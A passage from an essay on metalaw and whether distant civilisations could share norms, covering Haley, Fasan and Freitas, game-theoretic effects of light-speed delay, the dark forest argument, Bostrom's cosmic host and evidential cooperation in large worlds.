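Requiring aliens to follow the rule too does not solve the problem. Bohlander (2021) points out in *Metalaw* that when two sides want incompatible things, the rule's commands cancel each other out. Suppose aliens want the Earth's oceans and humans want to keep them. The rule requires humans to give up the oceans and aliens to let humans keep them. If both sides obey, each yields to the other, and the rule does not determine who gets the water. The rule works much better when the wishes concern different things. If humans want to avoid alien germs and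 aliens want to avoid human radio signals, both can have what they want.

Bohlander adapts a harder case from the space lawyer Patricia Sterns. Humans and aliens win a war as allies, and the aliens, whose custom is to enslave and eat the defeated, would be deeply offended if the humans did not join in. The Great Rule seems to require the humans to take part, and also to require the aliens to excuse them. The defeated have wishes too, and the rule provides no way to weigh the three parties' wishes against each other. Bohlander objects that the rule names no higher authority to settle such disputes and gives no guidance on compromise, which would be the only alternative to fighting. Haley did imagine an "Authority" that would license activities in space, but its jurisdiction covered only Earth and ships from Earth.

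Haley proposed staying away from a species whose wishes are unknown until the two sides could understand each other. That is a sensible default, but learning what others want requires some contact, and Freitas notes that contact may itself do damage. Even a radio message asking for permission could do harm, since radio is on Haley's own list of hazards. Staying away can also be harmful. If we saw an asteroid heading for a planet whose inhabitants had never answered us, we would have to guess whether they wanted us to deflect it.

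It is also unclear who decides what counts as harm. George Robinson, another space lawyer, argued that the standard is still human-centred if humans decide, and that humans lose their rights as an equal party if the aliens decide.

### Fasan's rules from reason

The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to replace the single rule with a code. In *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970), he started from Kant's categorical imperative, which says to act only on principles that one could want to be a law for everyone. Someone considering murder, for example, could not want everyone to be free to murder, because he might then be killed. Kant meant the imperative to hold for every rational being, not just humans.

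Fasan combined this test with five assumptions about the aliens: they are alive, meaning that they maintain internal order against entropy, the tendency toward disorder; they have intelligence, consciousness, free will and empathy; each side can physically detect the other; they exist or act in three-dimensional space; and they have at least some will to live. From these he derived eleven rules, which Freitas sets out with the reasoning behind them.

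| | Rule | Fasan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody may demand the impossible | No living thing can do it |
| 2 | No species has to obey a rule if that would amount to suicide | Life tries above all to preserve itself |
| 3 | All intelligent species have equal rights and value in principle | None that wants to live will accept inferiority, and none could let every species claim superiority |
| 4 | Each species may run its own affairs | Nobody has sovereignty over an equal |
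| 5 | Species must avoid harming one another | Harm increases disorder in intelligent life |
| 6 | Each species has a right to living space | All of them exist or act in space |
| 7 | Each may defend itself against harm | Otherwise rule 5 would not protect it |
| 8 | One species' survival comes before another's development | Only the living can develop |
| 9 | Whoever does damage must repair it | Victims might otherwise retaliate by force |
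| 10 | Species must keep their agreements | A broken promise harms those who relied on it |
| 11 | Helping others is an ethical duty, not a legal one | Nobody can demand that others harm themselves in order to help |

Freitas presents the whole list in descending order of importance, but Fasan, in an explanation Bohlander quotes, ranks only the first five rules and treats the rest as equally valid. The two highest rules are exemptions, so a species that had wrecked another's planet would not have to repair it if doing so would destroy the species responsible. Haley would presumably have disagreed, since he would rather have lost humanity than broken the landing conditions.

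The derivation of rule 3 is the weakest step. A species could want to live and still accept a lower rank, as individuals in many social species do within their groups. The categorical imperative does not exclude hierarchy either. A species could consistently want "the most capable species should decide for the rest" as a law for everyone, provided it was willing to obey any species more capable than itself. Without rule 3, rule 4 has no support.

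The argument against murder also depends on the murderer being vulnerable to being killed. An agent with backups on ten planets might be content to live under a law that let anyone destroy anyone else's body.

Fasan's second assumption also limits his conclusion. Aliens without empathy or free will could not violate metalaw, because they would not be parties to it. His rules therefore cover only the intelligent beings that resemble us in the ways that matter most to morality, which may not be all of them.

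Kant's ethics are also disputed among humans. In 1797 he maintained that if a murderer asks where his intended victim is, and one cannot avoid answering, one must tell the truth. Bohlander calls this result grotesque and complains that Fasan barely mentioned later philosophers' objections. If humans don't agree on the categorical imperative, we can't assume that every rational alien would accept it.

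### Freitas's rules from physics

Freitas had a different objection to Kant, who divided creatures into the rational and the non-rational. Freitas thought there might be several further levels of mind above ours, and that the categorical imperative could not govern dealings between such levels, just as it could not govern our dealings with beehives. He proposed replacing it with a code based on entropy alone, which he called "thermoethics".

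Freitas's main principle is that living beings should act so as to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Three "canons" follow, in order of priority: not to destroy order in other species, to preserve the information one has, and to create more. Freitas rederives many of Fasan's rules from these, sometimes with changes. For instance, a species may defend itself only if the defence destroys less order than it saves.

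Freitas's code has the advantage of not requiring empathy or free will, but physics creates a problem for it. A growing tree builds order in its own tissues and releases more disorder into its surroundings, mostly as heat. Every living thing does the same, so none can lower the total entropy of the universe, only raise it more slowly. Taken literally, the code's main principle would require living beings to do as little as possible, which is the opposite of what Freitas wanted. He could avoid this by measuring information instead, but he would then need a way to compare the information in a library with that in a coral reef.

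An alien could also accept all the physics and still not care about building order. Living things build order, but it does not follow that they ought to build as much of it as they can. They also produce heat, and that does not mean they ought to. A mind that wanted only to count grains of sand would have no reason to make ordering the universe its goal.

The code is also much less protective than Fasan's. Freitas holds that the more order an entity creates, the greater its rights. His "Rule of Submission" says that a species should accept what a more ordered species does to it, as long as the gain in information exceeds the disorder it suffers. The more ordered species would probably also be the one to calculate this. Suppose a highly advanced species would destroy 60 units of order on Earth and build something there containing 300. The first canon seems to forbid this, but the main principle,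 which is based on an act's total effect, seems to favour it.

### Insects and machines as parties

According to Freitas, the jurist Bueckling argued in 1960 that metalaw is possible only with beings capable of free moral decisions. Beings individually incapable of such decisions, "like insects", could not be parties to it, and humans would oversee them.

This applies the normative reading to extraterrestrials, but it assumes that the individual is the right unit. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, suggests that antlike creatures with a group mind could develop advanced technology even though no single member was intelligent. If such a colony could negotiate a treaty and explain why it had broken one, it could be a party as a state can, and the abilities of each ant would not matter.

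Beings who can't be parties don't necessarily need an overseer. Humans could leave them alone, as Haley's landing conditions would require. The category is also easy to abuse. Colonisers on Earth often judged the people whose land they wanted to be politically unorganised. In 1965 another jurist, Seara Vázquez, held that humans would have the right to colonise, though not in the classic way, extraterrestrials who were "not politically organized".

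Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, notes that many people now think our first contact may well be with an artificially intelligent machine, perhaps one far removed in time from its builders. The machine might be intelligent without being sentient, free or mortal. We could then safely make only two of Fasan's five assumptions, those about physical detection and three-dimensional space.

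Instrumental convergence could partly replace the will to live, but the machine would then want to survive only as a means to its goals. Once a probe had finished its work, it might not object to being destroyed, and it might have no interest in a law whose second-highest rule protects it from suicide. Korbitz suggests looking for better concepts in the law of robots and of animals. He also warns against using metalaw, in its present state, to justify restricting research such as sending messages to the stars.

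### Is metalaw just human law?

Bohlander makes a more general criticism of Haley, Fasan and Freitas. All three tried to escape a human point of view, but only humans have taken part in the discussion, and the only civilisation they could study was their own. He also rejects the hope that advanced aliens would be ethical because they were rational. He points out that Nazi Germany had very advanced science, and that intelligent criminals are more dangerous than stupid ones. The first aliens we met might even be outlaws among their own kind. He expects any actual negotiation to depend on power, as it does between states.

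Bohlander is right that only humans have contributed to these rules, but the origin of an idea does not settle how widely it applies. Humans also worked out arithmetic on their own, and Minsky gave reasons to expect that aliens would discover it too. Bohlander's point does show that nobody has been able to test these rules on anyone other than humans.

Metalaw is best defended as a set of rules that two very different agents would each have reason to accept, rather than as a complete code derived from the nature of life or reason. Some of Fasan's rules do well by this standard. An agent gains nothing by demanding the impossible, whatever it wants. Keeping agreements benefits any two agents that can gain from trade, recognise each other and expect to deal again. A ban on harm benefits both if each can hurt the other. Equal value and the duty to repair damage are harder to justify this way,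 because they would require a strong party to give something up for a weak one.

An agent too powerful for anyone to hurt has no selfish reason to accept even this short list, and the same is true of Hart's minimum content of law.

Humans can still use metalaw to guide their own behavior when they are the stronger side. They could adopt Haley's landing conditions without any alien's agreement. Bohlander thinks this is the main use left for metalaw research, and he recommends starting from human rights law and the laws of war. Those would need some rethinking. Suppose a ship carrying most of a nomadic species arrived in orbit, and humanity would face enslavement or extinction unless it destroyed the ship. Human law forbids genocide, but its drafters were thinking of conflicts within one species. Fasan's rules don't clearly settle the case either, because they rank survival above development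 but not one species' survival above another's.

### What evolution predicts about aliens

Fasan had to make assumptions about what aliens are like. Some evolutionary biologists think we can predict a little about them from the theory of natural selection. Selection occurs wherever things copy themselves, the copies vary and pass on their variations, and some variants leave more copies than others. This doesn't depend on DNA or on conditions on Earth. Selection is also the only known process that can produce things that look designed without a designer. Any alien more complicated than a self-copying molecule should therefore be a product of selection, or have been made by something that was.

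Complex aliens should also have something that limits conflict between their parts. A complex body has many parts doing different jobs for a shared purpose, but selection tends to make anything that copies itself serve its own reproduction. On Earth, life became more complex mainly through a few "major transitions", in which things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, one microbe moved into another to form the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each transition required something that removed nearly all conflict between the parts.

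Close cooperation has usually evolved in groups that pass through a bottleneck, which makes their members closely related. An animal grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells are clones, and a skin cell can pass on its genes by helping the sperm or eggs. Insect societies seem to have begun with queens that mated only once, so their offspring were full siblings. Unrelated partners can get a similar result by reproducing together, as aphids do with the bacteria that supply them with nutrients. Slime moulds form groups from cells that may not be clones, and have developed only a limited division of labour.

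If the argument is right, complex aliens will consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that limits conflict. They might even have more levels than life on Earth, such as a society made up of whole societies that can't survive apart. This gives the functional reading of governance some support beyond Earth. But the mechanism need not be policing, since bottlenecks give the parts the same interests and so greatly reduce the need for it.

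The argument rests on theory and one planet's history, so it could be wrong if selection can build complex bodies in some other way. It also predicts cooperation only within an alien's body, not between aliens and us. Cells cooperate because they are closely related or reproduce together, and neither would be true of humans and extraterrestrials. Cooperation within an organism can even make it more dangerous to others, as with a tiger, which hunts well because its cells cooperate almost perfectly. The argument also doesn't show that aliens would live at peace with one another, since humans go to war even though their bodies are the product of several major transitions.

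Most of this does not apply to designed minds. The makers of an alien machine would presumably have evolved, but the machine's parts could work together because an engineer had built them to. Those parts might never have had conflicting interests, in which case the machine would need no mechanism for suppressing them. Its goals also need not include survival or reproduction. Selection could start again if such machines copied themselves with occasional errors and some versions spread faster than others. After enough generations, the most common machines would be the ones best at copying themselves, whatever their designers had wanted.

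## Can civilisations too far apart to police each other have shared norms?

Fasan's rule that whoever does damage must repair it depends on the threat that victims might otherwise retaliate by force. If the two planets are 100 light years apart, retaliation would arrive at least 200 years after the attack was launched, because the attack and the response would each take at least a century to travel between them.

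### What delay does to a threat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected faced punishment from the next round on. Suppose instead that payoffs come once a year and the punishment takes *d* years to arrive. The defector collects *T* = 5 for *d* years and *P* = 1 in every later year, which is worth [*T*(1 − δ*ᵈ*) + *P*δ*ᵈ*]/(1 − δ). Cooperating is still worth *R*/(1 − δ), with *R* = 3. Cooperating is at least as good when

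δ*ᵈ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 0.5.

At 100 light years, *d* is 200, so δ must be at least 0.9965, which means a civilisation must discount the future by no more than about 0.35 per cent a year.

| Distance | Round trip at light speed | Highest yearly discount that still allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 light years (the star Epsilon Eridani) | 21 years | 3.2% |
| 20.4 light years (the star Gliese 581) | 41 years | 1.7% |
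| 100 light years | 200 years | 0.35% |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 0.035% |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 0.000014% |

These figures assume that the sanction travels at the speed of light, as it would if one civilisation punished another by ending a useful broadcast. If the sanction had to come by ship at a quarter of that speed, the limit at 100 light years would fall to 0.14 per cent.

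If a civilisation discounts the future only because it might die out, the condition requires at least an even chance that it will still exist when the sanction arrives. A government that faces an election in four years would probably not meet this condition, though a machine with a fixed goal and many backups might meet it easily.

Cooperation requires less patience when there is little to gain by cheating. If the payoff for defecting were 3.1 instead of 5, civilisations 100 light years apart could cooperate at any discount rate below about 1.5 per cent a year. Rules that nobody is much tempted to break can therefore work over greater distances than rules that protect something valuable. A pure convention, such as which radio frequency to use, needs no penalties at any distance.

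### Would our own descendants fall out?

Distance could also make it hard for humans' descendants to understand one another. In a 2018 article in the journal Futures and a later summary in the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Torres argued that colonising space might make the annihilation of humanity more likely. The argument assumes that no other advanced life exists. Colonists on different planets would evolve apart, mainly by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge, until they could hardly read one another's intentions and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each side would then arm itself in case the other attacked, and the other would mistake the weapons for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

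Torres considers two remedies for civilisations' fear of one another and rejects both. The first is what the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a "Leviathan", a government with a monopoly on force that people set up to escape such fear. But police are of little use if they take decades to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 82 years to get from Earth to Gliese 581. The second is deterrence, which kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which knew who its enemy was. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim might not be able to tell who had attacked, and new weapons might leave nobody able to strike back.

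The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) takes the conclusion to be only that we could not rule out a catastrophic war. It also questions whether distance makes war more likely, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over.

Ćirković develops this objection in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Invaders would have to bring everything across light years, while the defenders would fight at home and could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. The invaders could get the same materials from billions of undefended stars. Even fanatics could spread their message with less effort by radio than by fleet. Ćirković also points out that signals take only hours to cross the Solar System but decades to pass between neighbouring stars. The worst problems Torres describes arise between colonies thousands or millions of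 light years apart, so they give little reason to avoid settling Mars.

This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but it is weaker against an attacker that wants only to destroy a possible threat. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers vessels so fast that they would arrive 0.15 seconds behind their own signals, leaving almost no time to react. Such weapons would be far beyond us, since bringing one kilogram to that speed would take about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than humanity uses in a year. But they would remove much of the defender's advantage.

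Ćirković adds that aggression is a legacy of natural selection, which "postbiological" descendants would leave behind. Losing aggression would not remove the security dilemma, which requires only fear and uncertainty.

Torres's premise that lineages must drift apart is open to doubt, because digital colonists could carry identical goals and check them regularly for copying errors. If all of them kept the same values, they would form a singleton on Bostrom's definition without any police. Their designers would have to choose those goals well, because a correction might take thousands of years to reach everyone.

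### The dark forest

If strangers already live nearby, nobody can give both sides the same goals in advance. The "dark forest" argument, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), holds that a civilisation in this position should hide and destroy any other it finds. The novel's two axioms, as paraphrased in the forum post *Alien Axiology*, are that survival is a species' primary goal and that populations grow exponentially. In a finite galaxy, growing populations eventually compete.

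The axioms justify striking first only if neither side can establish the other's intentions in time and a weak civilisation might overtake a strong one before its next message arrives. The attacker must also face no punishment from anyone else, and the strike must be likely to destroy its target, which is doubtful if the target has colonies around ten other stars.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines this last requirement. In Dam's model, a civilisation that wants to survive for as long as possible has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Ten of 16 earlier treatments of this choice assume that all the players are known, but in Dam's model no civilisation can be sure that it knows of all the others.

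Suppose the neighbour is certain to attack at every opportunity, which is about as good a case for striking as one could ask for. In an example with three turns, a civilisation that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of them, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is therefore ahead by 0.72. But an unseen third party might attack those that strike, or help those that refrain, and this could put striking behind by almost 0.9. If *w* is the probability that any third party acts, striking is certain to be the better bet only when

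(1 − *w*) × 0.72 ≥ *w* × 0.9,

which means that *w* is at most 0.445. Over 200 later turns, the limit falls to 0.039. Dam proves that it is below one half for every course of action, as long as an unseen witness might be as close as the neighbour.

The proof shows that if third parties are as likely as not to act, reasoning about the neighbour alone cannot settle whether to strike. This also applies to arguments for peace, so the proof does not show that striking is a mistake. In one of Dam's examples, a strike protects the striker by revealing it to a weak attacker. A stronger attacker is then less sure of finding the striker alive, so it uses its only weapon elsewhere.

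Distance helps the attacker here, as it helps the defector in the repeated game. If the first reply from an unseen witness takes five turns instead of one, the limit on *w* over six later turns rises from 0.40 to 0.77.

Torres argues that a crowded galaxy gives an attacker somewhere to hide, while some of the writers Dam cites argue that it contains witnesses the attacker has not detected. Which effect is larger depends on whether the witnesses can see the attack and whether they care. *Alien Axiology* argues that even a very strong species should not abuse its power, because a stronger one may always turn up. This argument assumes that the stronger species would find out how the other had behaved and treat it accordingly. In Liu's novel, two hostile species reach a stalemate through a similar mechanism, because one of them can reveal their positions to everybody else.

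### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) is more hopeful about what distant civilisations might expect of one another. The cosmic host is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the scale of everything that exists. Its members might be galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods.

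Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. We may be living in a simulation, in which case someone is running it. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, though he considers it uncertain, and arguably unlikely, that the observable part contains any besides ours. Some theories in physics imply many universes. Some religions imply a powerful deity. Humans might also create superintelligences that later become a host.

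Bostrom accepts that the members might be at odds with one another, but he thinks they could also arrive at norms. They might come to share values as they mature, negotiate where they can meet, or decide how to act based on what they expect of the others.

One reason to follow such norms is prudence, since the host might treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave. Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason. Cosmic norms might be part of morality. The host might know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about most things. Or we might owe it the kind of deference that people owe one another. For example, a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment should not close the window just because he can if everyone else wants it open.

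But the other passengers have asked for the window to be open, and as far as anyone knows, the host has not asked us for anything. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would be better at working out what the host wants. This is one reason he thinks the host may want us to build one, provided it becomes a "good cosmic citizen". He also suggests keeping some resources in reserve until we know more.

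The argument as a whole rests on five assumptions, each of which depends on those before it:

1. Rationality. Advanced minds elsewhere reason about their choices in ways that make sense to one another.
2. Coordination. At least some of them can act together across enormous distances.
3. Preferences. They have stable wishes about what happens in places they do not control. Some civilisations might have no interest in such places, or might prefer to hide.
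4. Normativity. Some of these wishes give us a moral or prudential reason to comply.
5. Discoverability. A superintelligence could find out what they are.

If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be only a 33 per cent chance that all five were true. The last assumption seems especially doubtful. Bostrom lists several ways in which the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of energy. He warns us against insisting on the scheme that seems fairest to us. But reason alone does not pick out one of these schemes, and a superintelligence with no outside evidence might guess which one the host uses little better than we could.

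### How a norm could travel

Civilisations that can exchange signals could develop norms much as people do, if they are patient enough. They could hold each other only to norms about behaviour they can check, which might be little more than what crosses the border between them. A treaty could forbid probes beyond an agreed line, because the other side would see them coming, but a ban on mistreating minds deep inside a civilisation's own territory would be much harder to verify.

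Bostrom suggests that the host could also influence regions it does not control, by making its conduct at home depend on how it predicts others will act elsewhere. Suppose humans care about some suffering creatures on a distant planet, and the civilisation in charge there will help them only if it predicts that humans treat their own AI systems well. Humans who believed this would have a reason to comply, even if no ship or message had ever reached them. The civilisation could use the same method to threaten to make the creatures suffer more. Between equals, this kind of influence resembles a bargain, but it is closer to domination if only one side can set the terms. It also requires one side to predict the other accurately, and the other to guess what the prediction depends on.

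The remaining possibility is that civilisations act alike because they think alike.

### Cooperation by resemblance

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) proposed what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The idea starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs in separate rooms. Each knows beforehand that the other is its twin but, unlike the programs that inspect each other's code, learns nothing about the other during the game. Any reasoning that leads one to cooperate will lead the other to cooperate too, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each.

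Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting, because neither program's choice affects the other's. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they would not cooperate in return.

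The next step is to replace the programs with civilisations. A large enough universe contains many that reason much as we do, including some too far away for light ever to pass between us. Some of them will have other goals. The last tenth of our resources might do little for our goals but a lot for theirs, and vice versa. Everybody would then do better if each civilisation spent a little on the others' goals. Nobody can propose or enforce this deal. But if we decide to take other civilisations' values into account, that is evidence that civilisations like ours are deciding the same. According to Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, this holds even if they never observe what we do.

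The argument assumes that we care what happens in places we can never reach, and that the civilisations closely resemble each other. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the other's choice is independent of yours, defecting is always better. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) proves a general version of this last result. When the players' choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibria of game theory remain, and in the main version of the model each civilisation then simply pursues its own goals.

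With a vast number of civilisations, our own sacrifice is a negligible part of the total. The result depends on how many of the civilisations that reason like us have different goals, because those that share our goals will also give resources away.

A simplified version of one of Treutlein's examples shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two goals, and each civilisation's contribution to a goal is the square root of the share of its resources that it spends on it. We believe that a fraction *p* of the civilisations that reason like us have the other goal, and they believe the same about ours. If every civilisation gives a share *x* to the goal it does not hold, the average contribution to our goal is

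(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*,

compared with 1 − *p* if nobody shares. The best value of *x* is *p*²/[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

| Similar reasoners with the other goal (*p*) | Best share to give away (*x*) | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Cutting *p* from 10 to 1 per cent makes the gain more than a hundred times smaller. The gain shrinks more slowly if the returns to spending on a goal diminish faster, as they do in a logarithmic version of the model.

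The calculation excludes civilisations that do not reason like us, so *p* is likely to fall as minds with other goals become stranger. This is awkward because trade requires the two sides to have different goals, while the evidence requires them to reason alike. Both conditions can be met, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a mind with a very odd goal to reason exactly as we do. But evolution and training shape goals and habits of thought together, and nobody knows how often minds with different goals reason alike. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers other humans, evolved aliens and AI systems separately. For other humans, he thinks the most important implication is that people who hope to fill the future with good lives and people who mainly want to prevent suffering should give more weight to each other's values.

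Cooperators must also settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein suggests they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. But he also shows that some parties can occasionally do better with a separate deal. Cooperators also need to know what the others want, and Oesterheld claims only that we can get at least weak evidence about that.

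### Norm, convention or coincidence?

Neighbouring civilisations that respond to a broken promise by ending a valuable exchange have norms in the ordinary sense, though the sanction may take decades. Civilisations that could never punish each other can still share a convention, such as using the same frequency because it gets their signals heard.

Even if every civilisation in the galaxy hid, hiding would not be a norm. Each civilisation would be responding separately to similar conditions, like people drinking water on a hot day. A frightened civilisation would keep hiding if the others stopped, and would be glad to see where they were.

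Cooperation by resemblance involves more than that, since each civilisation restrains itself only because it expects others to do so. But it is not a convention in Lewis's sense. A driver who learns that everyone else keeps to the left has good reason to do the same. If a civilisation cooperating by resemblance learned for certain what the others had done, its own choice would no longer be evidence about theirs, and it would do better to keep its resources. This kind of cooperation therefore depends on civilisations not knowing what the others have done, although ordinary norms usually grow stronger when members can watch one another.

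It also offers no way to deal with a mistake. If two civilisations work out the compromise differently, each will believe it has kept the bargain, and neither will hear a complaint. This might still count as governance on the broadest functional reading, because a shared way of reasoning shapes what each does and produces a joint result. It cannot count on the normative reading, because neither civilisation is answerable to the other. "Coordination" describes it better, but only if the two really do reason alike. Otherwise, a civilisation that gives up resources for distant strangers is being generous to strangers who are not doing the same for it.
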